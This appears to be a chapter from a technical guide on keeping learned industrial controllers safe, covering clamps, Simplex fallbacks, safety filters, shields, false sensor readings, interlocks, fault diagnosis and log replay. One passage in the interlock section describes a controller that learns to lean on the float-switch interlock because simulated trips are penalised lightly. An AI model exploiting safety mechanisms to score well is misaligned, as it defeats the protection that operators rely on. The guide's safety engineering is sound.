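Engineers can look for shared blind spots before they rely on a monitor. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend testing the monitor on deliberately altered data, which in a factory could be records with frozen, delayed or replayed sensor readings. Developers who keep adjusting a monitor until it passes will fit it to the tested faults, so they should hold back a few kinds of fault for a final test.

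## How is an abnormal output kept from causing harm?

Something between the learned controller and the equipment must limit, replace or block a harmful action within one control step, because an alarm alone does not stop the action. Engineers use fixed limits, a switch to a fallback controller, safety filters or, where the controller picks from a list of actions, shields. Mechanisms with stronger safety guarantees require the designer to know more about the process.

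Bloor and colleagues distinguish statistical safety, where a controller stays within a limit on average, from hard safety, where it does so at every step. The process industries typically need hard safety, including during any training on real equipment. Standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee this, so the controller needs another safeguard.

### Fixed limits on actions

A clamp limits any proposed action to a permitted range. If the tank's clamp is set at 0.7 m³ per minute and the controller proposes 1.0, the valve gets 0.7. The clamp guarantees that the applied action stays within the range, and the designer needs to know only what the equipment tolerates to set it.

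Clamping the inflow at 0.7 does not guarantee a safe level. At that inflow, the level rises by 0.1 m a minute, so a tank at 3.6 m reaches its limit of 4.0 m in four minutes. Only a clamp at 0.5, the normal outflow, would rule out an overflow, but the controller could then never fill the tank.

A limit on how fast the action may change can even do harm. Suppose the level is 3.95 m, the inflow is 0.9, and the controller correctly proposes to shut the valve. A rate limit of 0.2 per step lets the inflow fall only to 0.7, and the level rises to 4.05 m. The limit should therefore apply only to opening the valve.

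Limits become more useful when they depend on the state of the process. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes such limits on a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. As the rover neared an obstacle, a simple program capped its speed at 1.5 metres a second, then at 1, and finally stopped it. The researchers set the distance for each step by experiment, because wheel slip would have made a calculated braking distance unreliable. The limits prevented a collision when the rover drove at a wall at its top speed of about 3 metres a second. They also worked when the researchers doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still finished its 20-metre course, but took the bends more slowly than the network had commanded.

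### The Simplex arrangement

In the Simplex arrangement, a fallback controller runs beside the learned one, and a switching rule selects which of them controls the equipment at each step. Engineers need to verify only the fallback and the switching rule, which are small enough to analyse, rather than the neural network. Researchers proposed the arrangement in the 1990s for trying out new controllers on dangerous equipment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as the runtime layer in its research agenda.

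The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can bring the process back without crossing a limit. This region can be smaller than the set of states within limits. For instance, if the inlet valve closes slowly, a tank filled to just below the rim may overflow whatever the fallback does. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) calls it a common error to treat the two sets as the same, since a monitor that switches outside the recoverable region acts too late. The fallback also needs more power over the process than the learned controller has, or it cannot undo what the learned controller did.

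Suppose the tank's fallback sets the inflow to 0.3 while the level is high, so that the level falls by 0.1 m a minute. The valve passes at most 1.0, so the level can rise by at most 0.25 m between two decisions. To keep the level from exceeding 4 m, the rule must switch to the fallback as soon as the level is above 3.75 m. With a threshold of 3.9 m, a command accepted at 3.89 m could raise the level to 4.14 m.

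Nesti and colleagues also built the arrangement on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. The fallback is a simple linear controller. For that controller, they estimated the recoverable region as an ellipsoid, and the monitor computes

xᵀPx

where x lists the angles and speeds of the rod and its supporting arm, and P is a matrix that sets the shape of the ellipsoid. The result is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. Above 1, the fallback takes over, and it returns control only when the value drops below 0.1. In one test, a strong push left the network driving the rod towards a fall, and the fallback caught it.

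This monitor checks only the current state, so a single bad command could in principle carry the rod out of the recoverable region before the next check. Preventing this requires predicting one step ahead, like the 0.25 m allowance for the tank. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out because their computer had little spare processing time and their estimate of the region was cautious. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

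Their monitor also switches when the network's output is late. This could realistically happen, since the longest of 10,000 measured round trips through the network took 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle.

The designer must know how the process behaves under the fallback and how far one bad command can move it. If the designer is right about both and the measurements are correct, the process stays within its limits whatever the learned controller outputs.

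### Safety filters

Switching replaces the learned controller completely, even when a small correction would be enough. A safety filter keeps it in charge and looks for the nearest safe action:

minimise over u: (u − u_proposed)², subject to a safety condition

The condition has to cover more than the next step because a process can be within its limits and still be unable to avoid crossing them later, as the review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out. Filters therefore rely on an invariant set, a set of states that the process never has to leave once it is inside. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) sorts filters into three families by how they find or use such a set.

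The first family uses a barrier function h, which is positive inside the set and zero at its boundary. For the tank, h is the margin below the rim, 4.0 minus the level. The filter requires that

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ is the largest share of the margin that the process may use up in one step.

At a level of 3.6 m, the margin is 0.4 m. The controller proposes an inflow of 1.0, which would raise the level to 3.85 m and leave a margin of only 0.15 m. With γ = 0.25, the filter requires a margin of at least 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 m, so the level may rise by at most 0.1 m, to 3.70 m. The filter therefore reduces the inflow to 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7.

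If the controller keeps outputting 1.0, the filter reduces this to 0.65 in the next minute (3.775 m) and 0.61 in the minute after (3.83 m). The margin shrinks by a quarter each time and never reaches zero. The filter interferes less when γ is larger, and with γ = 0.5 it would have allowed a first action of 0.9.

The designer needs a barrier function, the limits of the actuator, and equations for how each action changes the state. The barrier function is obvious for a tank, but finding one for a reactor with a dozen interacting temperatures can be a research project. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that simplifies the problem by permitting only affine barrier functions, whose boundaries are flat. These are easy to compute but have to be overly cautious to be safe.

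Errors in the equations weaken the guarantee. If the outlet clogs and the outflow drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the inflow of 0.7 that the filter allows raises the tank to 3.75 m instead of the predicted 3.70 m. The same error recurs every minute, and the tank overflows in the fourth minute. A designer who knows that the outflow can fall to 0.4 can build that value into the filter. The filter then allows an inflow of 0.6 at 3.6 m and prevents an overflow even with the clog, but the tank can't fill beyond 3.8 m while the outlet is clean.

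A predictive safety filter, the second family, computes a plan at every step. It allows the proposed action if some sequence of later actions would keep the process within limits and end in a state where it can remain. At 3.6 m, this filter would allow the proposed 1.0, because shutting the valve a minute later brings the level from 3.85 m back to 3.60 m. If the controller proposed 1.0 again at 3.85 m, the filter would reduce it to 0.8, which fills the tank exactly to the rim. This filter intervenes later than the barrier filter and leaves less room for modelling error.

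For a robot arm, the plan can be a braking motion. The filter simulates the proposed movement followed by braking. If the simulated arm touches nothing, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise it carries out the braking motion that the filter checked one step earlier.

The third family uses reachability analysis to compute the largest possible safe set in advance and then keeps the process inside it. This approach interferes the least, but Nesti and colleagues warn that the calculations can need more memory and time than a real-time computer has, and that they scale poorly to processes with many variables.

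Factories rarely have good equations for their processes, so some researchers try to learn the filter too. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, train one that keeps the mathematical structure of a predictive filter but learns its parameters by trial and error. This structure lets them formally certify lasting safety, which an ordinary neural network would not allow. In numerical tests, the filter was safer than a conventional predictive filter and made fewer or smaller changes to the controller's actions, but they did not test it on equipment.

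### Shields for discrete actions

When a controller chooses from a list, as the Darmstadt controller does from 81 combinations of settings, a shield can compute in advance which choices are safe in each state.

Könighofer and colleagues describe the calculation as a game between the controller and its environment. The designer supplies a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety, and a rule such as "the store never exceeds 85 °C". An algorithm then finds every action that leaves the controller able to obey the rule indefinitely, whatever the environment does within the model. A pre-shield removes all other actions before the controller chooses, while a post-shield replaces the controller's choice if it is unsafe.

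The Darmstadt developers' block on stopping an engine within three hours of starting it is a simple pre-shield, but it doesn't look ahead. Suppose a running engine warms the store by 5 °C an hour. If the controller starts the engine when the store is at 75 °C, the store reaches its 85 °C limit after two hours, but the block keeps the engine running for another hour. The store exceeds the limit even though each step obeyed the rule in force at the time. A shield that applied both rules in advance would forbid starting the engine when the store is above 70 °C.

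The shield guarantees that no sequence of choices can break the rule while it is active and the model is right. However, the model can become very large. A model that tracks the running time of two engines, each from 0 to 60 three-minute steps, and one store temperature, in whole degrees from 45 to 85, has about 153,000 states and 12 million state-action pairs. Including all three temperature sensors in that store raises the number of pairs to 21 billion.

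One option is to check only the next few steps while the process runs. Könighofer and colleagues caution that this has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits settings where the controller can wait for an answer. A delay of a few seconds is perhaps acceptable in a heating network, but not in a robot arm. When the environment is partly random, a probabilistic shield blocks actions whose chance of staying safe is below a threshold. This replaces a guarantee of safety with a risk level that the site has to choose.

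### When the measurements are wrong

Every mechanism that depends on the state starts from a measurement, so a sensor error can lead to harm even when the mechanism works as designed. Suppose the tank's sensor reads 0.3 m low, showing 3.6 m when the true level is 3.9 m. The barrier filter applies 0.7 as before. After one minute the reading is 3.70 m, but the true level is 4.0 m, which is the height of the rim. In the second minute the filter allows 0.65, which would raise the true level to 4.075 m if the wall were high enough. Instead, 0.15 m³ spills over the rim. The reading then stays at 3.70 m, and another 0.15 m³ spills every minute.

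If engineers know the sensor's largest possible error, they can allow for it. With a possible error of 0.3 m, the filter treats a reading of 3.7 m as the rim. At a reading of 3.6 m it allows only 0.55, and the tank is safe. However, whenever the sensor is correct, the top 0.3 m of the tank goes unused, which is 0.6 m³ of its 8 m³.

Such an allowance doesn't work against someone who falsifies the readings, because a falsified reading can be wrong by any amount. Al-Eryani examines when a switching monitor can keep its guarantee even if an intruder controls up to q of its measurement channels. This monitor lets the learned controller run until the process has actually left a set region. Without measurement noise, the guarantee holds if and only if, whichever 2q channels are removed, the rest still determine whether the process is on the safe side of its limit.

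A monitor can work out a tank's level despite false readings if the tank has enough level sensors. If there are two sensors, one of which may be false, and they read 3.6 m and 3.9 m, the monitor cannot tell which is correct. With three, the two correct sensors agree, so the monitor can reject the third. If two sensors may be false, four are not enough because the readings can split two against two, so the tank needs five. In general, if q sensors may be false, the tank needs 2q + 1, because with fewer, a different set of q false sensors could explain the same readings.

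The condition applies only to the quantities the monitor needs. The tank's monitor needs the level, so it doesn't matter if false readings hide the liquid's temperature. In Al-Eryani's example network, stating the limit over fewer quantities let the monitor tolerate two or three false channels instead of one, depending on the limit.

With too few sensors, a monitor cannot protect both safety and production. Al-Eryani's preferred design acts on the worst state consistent with the readings. If the readings are 3.6 m and 3.9 m, it assumes 3.9 m and switches to the fallback. The tank stays safe, but anyone who controls one sensor can interrupt the learned controller at will. No monitor that reads only those sensors can prevent this.

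A better solution is to include measurements that an intruder can't reach. If these trusted channels are enough to determine the level, the estimate can stay correct even when all the other channels are false. On the tank, one float switch wired directly to a relay can be more useful than several extra sensors on the same network.

The proof assumes a linear process model and a fixed set of false channels, and Al-Eryani's test used a simulated mobile-phone network. With ordinary noise, the guarantee is only probabilistic. The reasoning about sensors still applies to factories, and it covers accidental faults as well as tampering, since a stuck sensor is another channel that may be wrong.

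### What the protection costs in experiments

The most detailed figures on switching come from simulations. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested nine learned controllers on three benchmarks: a car following another car, an engine's fuel injection and a chemical reactor. Every five seconds, a monitor estimated the chance of an unsafe state within the next ten steps. If the estimate was above 80%, a conventional controller took over.

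The table gives averages over 100 runs for five of the nine. "Safe" is the share of time steps that met the safety requirement, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front. "Performance" is the share that met a performance target, such as staying close to the chosen speed. Xie and colleagues do not report results for the reactor's fallback on its own.

| Simulated process | Safe: learned alone | Safe: with switching | Safe: fallback alone | Performance: learned alone | Performance: with switching | Performance: fallback alone |
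|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following, network 1 | 51.1% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 91.0% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Car following, network 2 | 53.1% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 81.6% | 69.2% | 64.8% |
| Fuel injection, network 1 | 84.5% | 75.9% | 71.8% | 77.0% | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| Fuel injection, network 2 | 78.6% | 70.0% | 71.8% | 69.0% | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| Chemical reactor | 83.6% | 100% | – | 69.9% | 100% | – |

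In the first row, switching nearly doubled the safe share, but the fallback alone gave almost the same result. The learned controller added almost nothing, so a company could have saved the cost of training it. In the second row, the learned controller improved performance slightly at the same level of safety.

The fuel-injection fallback was worse than the networks on both measures, so each switch gave control to the weaker controller. With network 2, the combination scored slightly below both the network and the fallback. The gap to the fallback is less than two percentage points and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that switching helped. In the other four cases, all with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, safety rose or stayed the same and performance improved slightly.

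These fallbacks were all ordinary controllers that came with the benchmarks. None was verified in the Simplex sense, and the car-following one was unsafe in 2.6% of steps. Before a site relies on switching, its engineers should therefore run the fallback alone over the same range of conditions as the learned controller and compare the two.

Developers on an industrial project report the same tension between safety and output. For the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS built a protective layer around a learned controller that moves a robot arm near a human worker. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The developers list the ways the controller could go wrong, choose a countermeasure for each, and combine the countermeasures in an "envelope"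 that protects, monitors and checks the controller.

Fraunhofer IKS simulated 10,000 scenarios in which the arm carried a cube to a target while a worker entered its space in different ways. According to the institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, each countermeasure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and all of them together raised it further. The arm finished its task in a smaller share of scenarios, because the envelope sometimes intervened when the controller would have stayed safe without it. Fraunhofer IKS calls the lost productivity acceptable, but it built the system and its summary doesn't give the percentages for safety or task completion, so a factory would have to measure the loss on its own tasks.

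### Too much caution, rapid switching and missing safe states

Needless interventions usually come from margins that the designer had to add to cover uncertainty. In a corridor two metres wide, large safety zones at the rover's sides would have stopped it repeatedly. Its builders made the side zones smaller, which was defensible only because the network normally drove at no more than 1 metre a second. Better information is a sounder remedy where a site can afford it. The filter that assumes an outflow of 0.4 won't let a tank fill beyond 3.8 m, even when the outlet is clean. With a flow meter on the outlet, the filter could use the actual outflow and would not need that margin.

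Control can switch rapidly back and forth if the fallback corrects the process and a learned controller that is still faulty disturbs it again. Suppose the learned controller always outputs 1.0, and the tank's rule switches to the fallback and back at the same level, 3.75 m. The level then oscillates between 3.70 and 4.00 m, with four switches every seven minutes. Each switch moves the valve abruptly, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a process unstable.

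Two separate thresholds slow the switching. If the fallback keeps control until the level has dropped to 3.25 m, the four switches take 21 minutes. The pendulum's thresholds of 1 and 0.1 have the same purpose. But a wide gap only spaces the switches out, so a persistent fault also requires a lock, such as a rule that after three handovers in an hour the fallback stays in charge until a person releases the lock.

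*Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2025) describes a control system tested on a real 6,000 kg wheeled robot. A neural network controls the wheel speeds until the speed error passes a threshold, and then an adaptive controller takes over for the rest of the run. The adaptive controller withstands disturbances better than the network but follows the desired speed less accurately. The one-way switch prevents the system from switching back and forth, but a brief disturbance that triggers it reduces accuracy for the rest of the job.

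Their robot also has a second layer, which shuts it down if the disturbance becomes too strong for the adaptive controller. This assumes that stopping is safe. It is safe for the tank, because an operator can close the inlet and leave it. But a reactor whose contents give off heat keeps heating up after the feed stops, so it still needs cooling. A stationary robot arm may also be in the way of a moving person.

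If no state is safe indefinitely, the fallback has to keep the process running in a reduced but stable way, and shutdown needs a planned sequence with its own controller. A predictive filter helps because it blocks any action that would leave no safe sequence of actions to follow. For the robot, designers can settle for the movement with the lowest estimated risk of collision in the next few moments, which again provides statistical safety.

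A fallback may also cover only part of the operation. If engineers have verified it only for steady production, the learned controller has no verified fallback during a start-up. Until someone verifies one, an operator or the old control program should run start-ups.

### Handing over to an operator

At 3.6 m with an inflow of 1.0, the tank overflows in 1.6 minutes. An operator who first has to notice the alarm, find the right screen and work out what is happening will probably be too late. In a fast process, the automatic fallback should therefore act first and put the process in a condition that gives the operator time to think.

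For the tank, the fallback could lower the level to 3.0 m and then set the inflow to 0.5. Even if the true outflow were 0.48 and the fallback did not correct for this, the level would rise by only 0.01 m a minute, and the operator would have 100 minutes to respond.

When a PID controller takes over after hours of idling, its accumulated error is meaningless and could make the valve jump. To avoid this, engineers have the idle controller continuously track the actual valve position, so that its first command equals the last one applied.

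After a switch to the fallback, the operator needs to see the reason for the switch, the measurement that triggered it, and both the proposed and the applied action. If the screen shows only the applied inflow of 0.7, a controller that has been proposing 1.0 all morning appears to be working normally. Showing the number of filter interventions per hour lets the operator notice this problem before the fallback is needed.

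The learned controller should regain control only through a deliberate act. After a safety stop, the rover's network stays disconnected until a person acknowledges the stop. A factory could also ask that person to state the cause, because a process settling down under the fallback is not evidence that the learned controller has recovered.

A fallback that never runs can fail without anyone noticing until an emergency. A site can test the fallback, and keep its operators in practice, by running the process on it for one scheduled shift a month, with an operator making the decisions. Production suffers a little during that shift.

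### Why interlocks must be independent

Filters and fallbacks reduce how often the process gets near a dangerous limit. The interlock protects the process when they fail, which it can do only if it doesn't fail at the same time.

Suppose the filter and the interlock each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If their failures are unrelated, they fail together once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of the filter's failures come from a level sensor that the interlock also uses, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. The shared sensor makes an overflow about eleven times as likely, even though each device is as reliable as before.

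If an interlock used the same signal from the sensor that reads 0.3 m low, it would receive a reading of 3.70 m as the tank spilled and would not act. A separate float switch at 3.95 m would trip half a minute after the filter applied its 0.7, and could close a second valve in the inlet pipe. The switch needs no model of the tank or estimate of the outflow, and it works the same way regardless of which controller is in charge or what that controller learned.

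Another common weakness is running the network and the safety functions on the same computer. Nesti and colleagues ran both on one chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated parts. On the pendulum, the network's part had no direct access to the sensors or the motor, which were connected to the part holding the monitor and the fallback. This protects the fallback well against software faults and intruders on the network's side. But both parts stop if the chip or its power supply fails, so the interlock still needs its own hardware.

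The learned controller must not be able to disable the interlock or change its threshold, and the engineers who train it must not let it rely on the interlock for normal control. If a simulator penalizes trips only lightly, a controller may learn to fill the tank at full speed until the float switch stops it, and still score well in training. On the real tank, it would trigger the interlock several times a day, when the safety calculation may have assumed once a year.

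## How do engineers find the cause of a fault?

Once a fallback controller or an operator has steadied the process, engineers can look for the cause. The alarm alone rarely identifies it, because a leak, a bad sensor, a programming error and a badly learned rule can all cause the same change in a tank's level. Engineers narrow down the causes by comparing several residuals, each sensitive to different faults, and by rerunning the controller on its recorded inputs.

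### Patterns of residuals

The tank's simplest residual comes from its mass balance, since any liquid that flows in and doesn't flow out must raise the level. In cubic metres per minute,

r = 2 × (change in measured level) − (inflow − 0.5)

where 2 is the base area in square metres and 0.5 is the normal outflow. In a healthy tank, r is zero apart from noise.

Suppose the inflow is 0.5 and the tank starts to leak 0.02 m³ a minute. The level falls by 0.01 m a minute, so r is 2 × (−0.01) − 0 = −0.02. If the tank is sound but its level sensor drifts down by 0.01 m a minute, the reading falls at the same rate and r is again −0.02. A longer record doesn't help to tell the two faults apart, because they produce the same numbers every minute.

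Engineers can tell them apart by adding a second level sensor, B, to the original, A. They can then compute the balance separately from each sensor's readings and also subtract B's reading from A's.

| Fault | Balance from A (m³/min) | Balance from B (m³/min) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 0.02 m³/min | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| A drifts down 0.01 m/min | −0.02 | 0 | falls 0.01 m a minute |
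| B drifts down 0.01 m/min | 0 | −0.02 | rises 0.01 m a minute |
| A reads a constant 0.3 m low | 0 | 0 | −0.3 m |
| Inflow meter reads 0.02 m³/min too high | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |

Engineers isolate a fault using a fault signature matrix, in which each row shows which residuals a particular fault makes nonzero. They look for the row that matches the observed residuals. Because real residuals are noisy, they use a statistical test, like those used to set alarm thresholds, to decide which ones differ from zero.

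The fourth row shows a weakness of the mass balance. The balance uses only changes in level, so a constant offset disturbs r only for the minute when it first appears, then cancels out. The difference between the two sensors' readings continues to show the offset but not which sensor is wrong, since B reading 0.3 m high would give the same difference. Three sensors could settle this by majority vote. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020), a study of a car engine, contrasts voting with residuals from a model, which save the weight and cost of extra sensors. If a sensor drifts, the tank's mass balance can show which one is wrong without a third sensor.

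The leak and the faulty inflow meter have identical rows, and a third level sensor would not tell them apart, but a short test can. If the operator shuts the inlet for five minutes, the level falls by 1.25 m in a sound tank and by 1.30 m in a leaking one. If the meter is faulty and its error is proportional to the flow, the error disappears when nothing flows, and the level falls by 1.25 m. Such tests disturb production, so *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) computes a test signal with limited energy. In a simulated system under feedback control, the signal identified the correct model of the system after 400 time steps.

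Engineers can look for identical rows before they build anything. The analysis needs only a list of which variables appear in which equations, without numerical values (*Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, 2019). In *Robust Fault Diagnosis for Pipelines* (2014), the first three residuals could detect faults in the pumping system and the pressure sensors but not tell them apart. Eliminating the unknown pressure at the middle of the line from the equations produced more residuals, and with these added, every fault had its own pattern. Where some equations are unknown, *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses the same kind of analysis to choose the variables for each residual and trains neural networks on data from normal operation to make the predictions.

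An extra sensor can help engineers detect a fault without letting them identify its cause. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) found that a friction fault looked the same as a change in the outside disturbance. A sensor for the disturbance would make the friction fault detectable, but engineers could not distinguish it from a fault in the new sensor.

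### What feedback hides

The leak was easy to see because the inflow stayed at 0.5. But a controller that holds the level at 3.0 m opens the valve when the reading falls. The inflow settles at 0.52 and the reading returns to 3.0 m. The valve position is now the only sign of the fault, so an operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong while the tank loses 1.2 m³ an hour.

With the drifting sensor, the controller also settles at 0.52 and the reading stays at 3.0 m. But the true level rises by 0.01 m a minute, so the tank overflows after 100 minutes. The same thing happens in an electrolyser, which makes hydrogen by passing a current through water. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) points out that if the current sensor is faulty, the measured current settles at the setpoint but the true current does not.

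The residual r is still −0.02 in both cases, because it includes the inflow. A constant offset is harder to find. If sensor A reads 0.3 m low, the controller holds the true level at 3.3 m with a normal inflow of 0.5, so neither the valve nor the balance shows anything unusual.

A learned controller can make a valve's position harder to interpret. If the controller also responds to electricity prices, a valve that is slightly more open than yesterday may indicate a leak or cheaper electricity. Engineers need to compare the valve's position with the one expected under the same conditions.

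*Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) works through a well-known case of masking in the Tennessee Eastman simulator. The cooling water entering a condenser suddenly warms, and about 32 of the 52 recorded variables start to oscillate. After about ten hours, all 41 measurements are back at their setpoints. Only the condenser's cooling-water flow, which the control system has increased, stays abnormal. A principal-component monitor with 12 retained directions flagged 33% of the faulty samples, not much more than the 25% of samples that were recorded before the recovery. A monitor that kept all 52 directions flagged every faulty sample, but it also flagged 15% to 27% of samples in three disturbances that the control loops fully compensate for.

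Engineers can also use the order in which variables depart from normal. When one of the simulator's feeds fails, the feed's flow measurement and valve change first, and the reactor pressure follows a few minutes later. The cooling system changes next, and within an hour the fault affects the product. Engineers can trace this sequence back to the feed, but tracing it requires accurate timestamps and sampling faster than the fault spreads.

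The same work also tests the method on two months of real data from 20 sensors on an amine tower, a column in a chemical plant. The method detected both foaming episodes that the operators had noted. For the first, it flagged only two measurements, while the monitor with all its directions also flagged two variables that were responding normally to the fault. Two episodes are too few to estimate an accuracy rate, and identifying the measurements that foam disturbs doesn't explain why the liquid foamed.

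### Replaying the log

Engineers use residuals to tell process faults from sensor faults. To find out whether the controller is at fault, they can rerun it on the inputs it received. This requires the current version, an earlier version with a good record, and a reference model that predicts how the process responds without relying on the controller's training data. For the tank, the mass balance is enough to serve as the reference model.

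Engineers begin by feeding the logged inputs to the current version of the controller. If its outputs differ from the logged proposed actions, the fault may be in the software. Someone may have installed the wrong file, the controller may have received an old reading, or an intruder may have changed something. Matching outputs don't rule out a software fault, because a wrong unit conversion would also affect the replay. Engineers should therefore also convert the raw readings with separately written code.

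Engineers next check the readings against the reference model and any redundant sensors. If the readings agree, they run the earlier version of the controller on the same inputs and use the reference model to predict how each version's action would affect the process.

Suppose the tank's target level is 3.5 m, its current level is 3.6 m, and the log shows a proposed inflow of 0.9. That inflow would raise the level to 3.8 m, further from the target, while an inflow of 0.4 would lower it to 3.55 m. If the replay gives 0.4, the fault is in the software. If the replay also gives 0.9 but the earlier version gives 0.4, the last update probably damaged the learned rule.

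| What the replay and the readings show | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Current version doesn't reproduce the logged action | Software |
| Action reproduced; balance wrong; level sensors disagree | Sensor |
| Action reproduced; balance wrong; level sensors agree | Process, or a flow meter |
| Readings consistent; current version acts badly, earlier version well | Learned rule, since the last update |
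| Readings consistent; both versions act badly | Learned rule, an older flaw or an unfamiliar state |
| Readings consistent; both versions act well | Something after the controller, such as a filter, an operator's change or the valve |

Faults can also occur together. A drifting sensor may push the controller into a state that its training never covered, where the controller's rule also fails. Engineers can test for this by correcting the sensor reading and replaying the step. If the action is still bad, the rule needs attention too.

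Replay is reliable for only one step at a time. If the earlier version had been controlling the level, it would have been 3.55 m a minute later, and the log has no readings for what would have happened next. A longer comparison has to simulate the missing readings with the reference model, whose errors add up. An error of 0.005 m a minute grows to 0.3 m in an hour.

Replay is even less reliable when a language model makes the decisions, because a provider's model can return different answers to identical requests even with its randomness setting at zero. For this reason, Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, asked models to diagnose each case twice with the same prompt before giving them any outside advice. A site can store the original answers so investigators can reconstruct what happened, but a new run may not repeat the fault.

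All of this requires a log that contains everything that influenced the action. Whatever the law demands, a site that wants to replay its controller needs to store the following at each step:

- the raw sensor readings, with the times of measurement and arrival
- the inputs exactly as the controller received them, after scaling and filtering
- the controller's internal memory and random seed, if it has them
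- the setpoints, operating mode and product
- the versions of the controller, its software and its limits
- the proposed action, each change to it and who or what made the change, the applied action, and the measured valve position
- alarms, interlock trips, operator interventions and maintenance work.

CISA and its partner agencies recommend logging timestamps, inputs and outputs. They also recommend giving the AI system its own identity in the log, separate from those of users and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator may be unable to tell the controller's command from an operator's.

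At one kilobyte per step, a year of one-minute steps in the tank's log would take up about half a gigabyte. A robot controller running a thousand times a second would produce 86 gigabytes a day, so the site might keep only the last few hours in full and save the periods around alarms permanently.

### Explanations of a network's output

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for a network's output. One common method, integrated gradients, compares the current inputs x with a baseline x′, such as normal operation:

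share of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope of the output with respect to input i, on the straight line from x′ to x)

Another method, SHAP, measures how much the output changes when an input is added to different combinations of the other inputs, then takes a weighted average of those changes.

Suppose the tank's controller has learned the rule

inflow = 0.5 + 0.4 × (target − level)

and its level sensor is stuck at 2.0 m while the target is 3.0 m. The inflow is 0.9. Against a baseline with both level and target at 3.0 m, where the inflow would be 0.5, integrated gradients attributes the whole increase of 0.4 to the level reading. This is correct and useful, because it directs the engineer to the sensor. But the attribution would be the same if the level really were 2.0 m. It describes what the controller responded to and contains no information about whether the reading was true.

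The choice of baseline also affects how credit is divided between the level and the target, even when the controller and the tank stay the same. If the engineer uses a baseline with both values at 2.0 m, the inflow there is also 0.5, but the target now gets all the credit and the level gets none.

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, compared SHAP and integrated gradients on a neural network that classifies faults in the Tennessee Eastman simulator. For a disturbance in the reactor's cooling water, both methods identified the reactor temperature, the cooling water's outlet temperature and the cooling valve. For a disturbance in the composition of a feed, SHAP identified the compressor's power use and the separator's cooling-water temperature, while integrated gradients identified the reactor's cooling-water temperature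 and cooling valve. None of these four variables measures composition. The methods disagreed on this second fault even though the network recognised both faults with 99% accuracy.

Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here, partly because the two variables it identified deviated further from normal. However, a variable that deviates a lot may be only a symptom of the fault. When one feed failed, the methods identified that feed's valve, which the control system had moved in response. The valve is a good place to start looking, but replacing it would not restore the feed.

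On a simulator, researchers can check an explanation against the known cause. *ABIGX* (2023) checks several methods against lists of root-cause variables drawn mainly from the simulator's documentation. Factory engineers have no such list, but they can test an explanation by replay. If they replace the stuck reading of 2.0 m with 3.0 m and the proposed inflow drops to 0.5, the level reading caused the action. They still need a second sensor or a dipstick to find the true level.

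CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to explore explanation tools, but say it is an open question whether these would be adequate for industrial control. The simulator results support that caution. Attribution can narrow down what engineers need to inspect, but it isn't enough to justify changing a controller.

### Language models as diagnosticians

Large language models can process alarms, trends and maintenance notes together, so researchers have begun to test them on root-cause analysis. Kim gave seven models numerical summaries of 150 Tennessee Eastman runs and had them choose among five faults and normal operation. The models averaged 64.67% accuracy, compared with 83.33% for a conventional classifier. When Kim also gave them the classifier's answer, their accuracy rose to 77.43%, still below that of the classifier alone.

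Each source was right in some cases where the other was wrong, and always picking the right one would have scored 92.76%. Most of the shortfall from that score came from models that did not adopt a correct answer they were given. The table shows how often this happened, and how often models dropped a correct diagnosis of their own, when Kim varied the set-up.

| What the models received | Classifier alone | Models with classifier | Correct advice not used | Own correct answer lost |
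|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answer | 83.3% | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sources | 83.3% | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| The same, with the model's own earlier diagnosis | 83.3% | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
| Answer from a different classifier | 84.0% | 78.2% | 116 of 272 | 10 of 72 |

The averages hide large differences between models. When only the classifier was right, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the classifier's correction 97% of the time, but when only Sonnet 5 was right, it kept its own answer a quarter of the time. In these disagreements, Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its own correct answers but accepted none of the classifier's corrections.

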